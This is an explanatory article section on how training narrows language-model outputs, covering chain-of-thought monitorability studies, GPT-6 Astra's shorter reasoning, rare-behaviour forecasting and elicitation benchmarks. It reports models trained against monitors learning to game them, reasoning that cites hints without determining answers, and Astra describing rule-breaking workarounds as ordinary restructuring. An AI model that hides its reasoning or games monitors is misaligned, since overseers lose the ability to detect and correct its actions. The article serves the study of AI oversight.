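Reasoning became easier to monitor early in training, although training didn't reward this. The measured early gains are probably somewhat too high, because taking the best score from several noisy checkpoints would show a gain even if nothing had changed. Not every test improved. The larger model, Qwen3-4B, became clearly harder to monitor on code when it was trained on science problems.

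Checkpoints with lower entropy, and so less varied outputs, usually had more monitorable reasoning, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models settled on a smaller set of reasoning patterns that are easier to follow. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with anything that falls steadily.

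The experiment with problem difficulty gives the idea some more support. Models trained on easy problems reached an average score of 0.39, and models trained on hard ones reached 0.21. Hard problems produce few correct answers to reinforce, so training sharpens the outputs less. But the models trained on hard problems also learned less in general, which alone could explain the difference.

A model can also score well on monitorability for the wrong reason. As monitorability rose, the models' internal attention shifted from the reasoning toward the original question. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't determine the answer. They tested for this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the final answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the monitorability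 scores. In the smaller model, the agreement varied more from task to task.

Developers could instead reward disclosure directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a GRPO reward based on two judgements by a separate, fixed model. The first uses only the final answer to judge whether it matches the outcome the hint pointed to, and the second uses only the reasoning to judge whether it openly cites the hint as a reason. The reward must not encourage false confessions, because a model whose reasoning cites every hint, whether or not the model used it, is as hard to monitor as one whose reasoning never mentions any. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned to game it.

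### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors, but its reasoning was also less informative in ordinary tests.

For those ordinary tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models had written about the same amount.

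Some of the gap remained even for longer reasoning. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of the change. In coding tasks that required breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint.

Other information became easier to find. On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better. On average, monitors that saw only actions and answers scored higher with Astra, but monitors that saw everything generally scored lower.

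It isn't clear that narrowing caused any of this. OpenAI reports that Astra has less tendency to put its reasoning into words and less need to. A more capable model may solve more problems without writing out the steps. Astra's architecture is another possible cause. It uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that this choice alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might take it further rather than because they were sure it had made Astra harder to monitor. Comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of architecture, ability and reward.

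### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Narrowing has a more predictable effect on testing before release. Suppose a customer service chatbot occasionally insults someone. The pass@k formula gives the chance that a test includes at least one insult, with insults counted in place of correct answers.

| True rate | Chance that 1,000 tests include an insult | Expected insults in 10 million conversations |
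|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |

Training that lowers the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 prevents nearly all of the insults, but the 1,000-conversation test will then almost certainly miss the hundred that remain. A developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate such risks without running that many tests. Their method relies on some prompts being much more likely than others to produce a bad reply. For each prompt in a small test set, they measure the probability of the behaviour, even if it is far too low to appear in ordinary sampling. They can do this by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence, without having the model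 write it.

They then use the riskiest prompts in the small set to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be. In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and after another such step, the riskiest of 100,000 would have about 1 in 60.

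Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Their forecasts also depend on the ten riskiest test prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts can make the forecasts inaccurate.

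### Producing rare behaviour on purpose

A forecast of how often a chatbot insults people doesn't show what the insults look like or what leads to them. The developer could instruct the chatbot to be rude and read the results, but those insults may be quite unlike the ones customers would get.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. A program then searched the billion replies for seven kinds of behaviour, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. This gave them real examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, which they used to test methods that try to produce the same behaviours with less computation.

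A good method should cover the different forms the behaviour takes and avoid forms the original model would almost never produce. Xun and colleagues measure the first with forward KL divergence and the second with reverse KL. In one of their tasks, choosing the best of several instructions took about 19,000 model runs and gave a forward KL of 25.1, which means a typical real example was about 80 billion times less likely under the instructed model than it should have been. Fine-tuning on real examples reduced this factor to about 22 but took 3.7 million runs, mostly to find the examples.

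Across all 21 tasks, no method was accurate with few runs. Instructions gave no further improvement after about 100,000 runs, and fine-tuning needed about a million to match them. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work clearly beat plain fine-tuning. The setting was also easy, with one small model, replies of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a simple text search can detect. If reward training makes a behaviour ten times rarer, the most accurate method needs ten times as many samples to find each real example.

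### When consistency helps

The strongest argument for narrowing is that much of the lost variety was bad. On mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of the variety lost in post-training had come from wrong answers. Astra may also have lost harmful behaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor can flag only what it can detect. If the monitors relied on Astra's reasoning, which is less informative, some of the drop could be misbehaviour they missed.

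Consistent models can also be easier to test and repair. Suppose the hospital tries two models on 500 questions. Model A gives bad advice on the same ten questions every time and never on the others. Model B gives bad advice 2% of the time on every question, so it also gives about ten bad answers per run, but mostly to different questions each time. Staff can block the topics Model A gets wrong or report them to the developer, but blocking the ten that Model B got wrong in one run would hardly help.

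However, asking each question three times would expose most of Model B's bad answers and none of Model A's. The hospital would do better with Model A if it can test the questions patients will ask, and with Model B if it must catch errors as they happen. Model A's advantage also disappears if patients phrase their questions in ways the test didn't include. Six days after release, OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card, saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

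*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety should treat the loss of variety as a central problem, partly because rare events often have the largest consequences. Its examples include unusual road situations for self-driving cars and uncommon patterns that expose security flaws. However, a model could handle each of these rare situations correctly by giving the same reply every time. The argument applies better when the overseer needs an unusual reply, such as the case against the model's own recommendation. Dierking and colleagues' deliberately one-sided models could hardly ever choose the opposing answer on request, so an overseer who asked them for a second opinion would usually have received the same opinion again.
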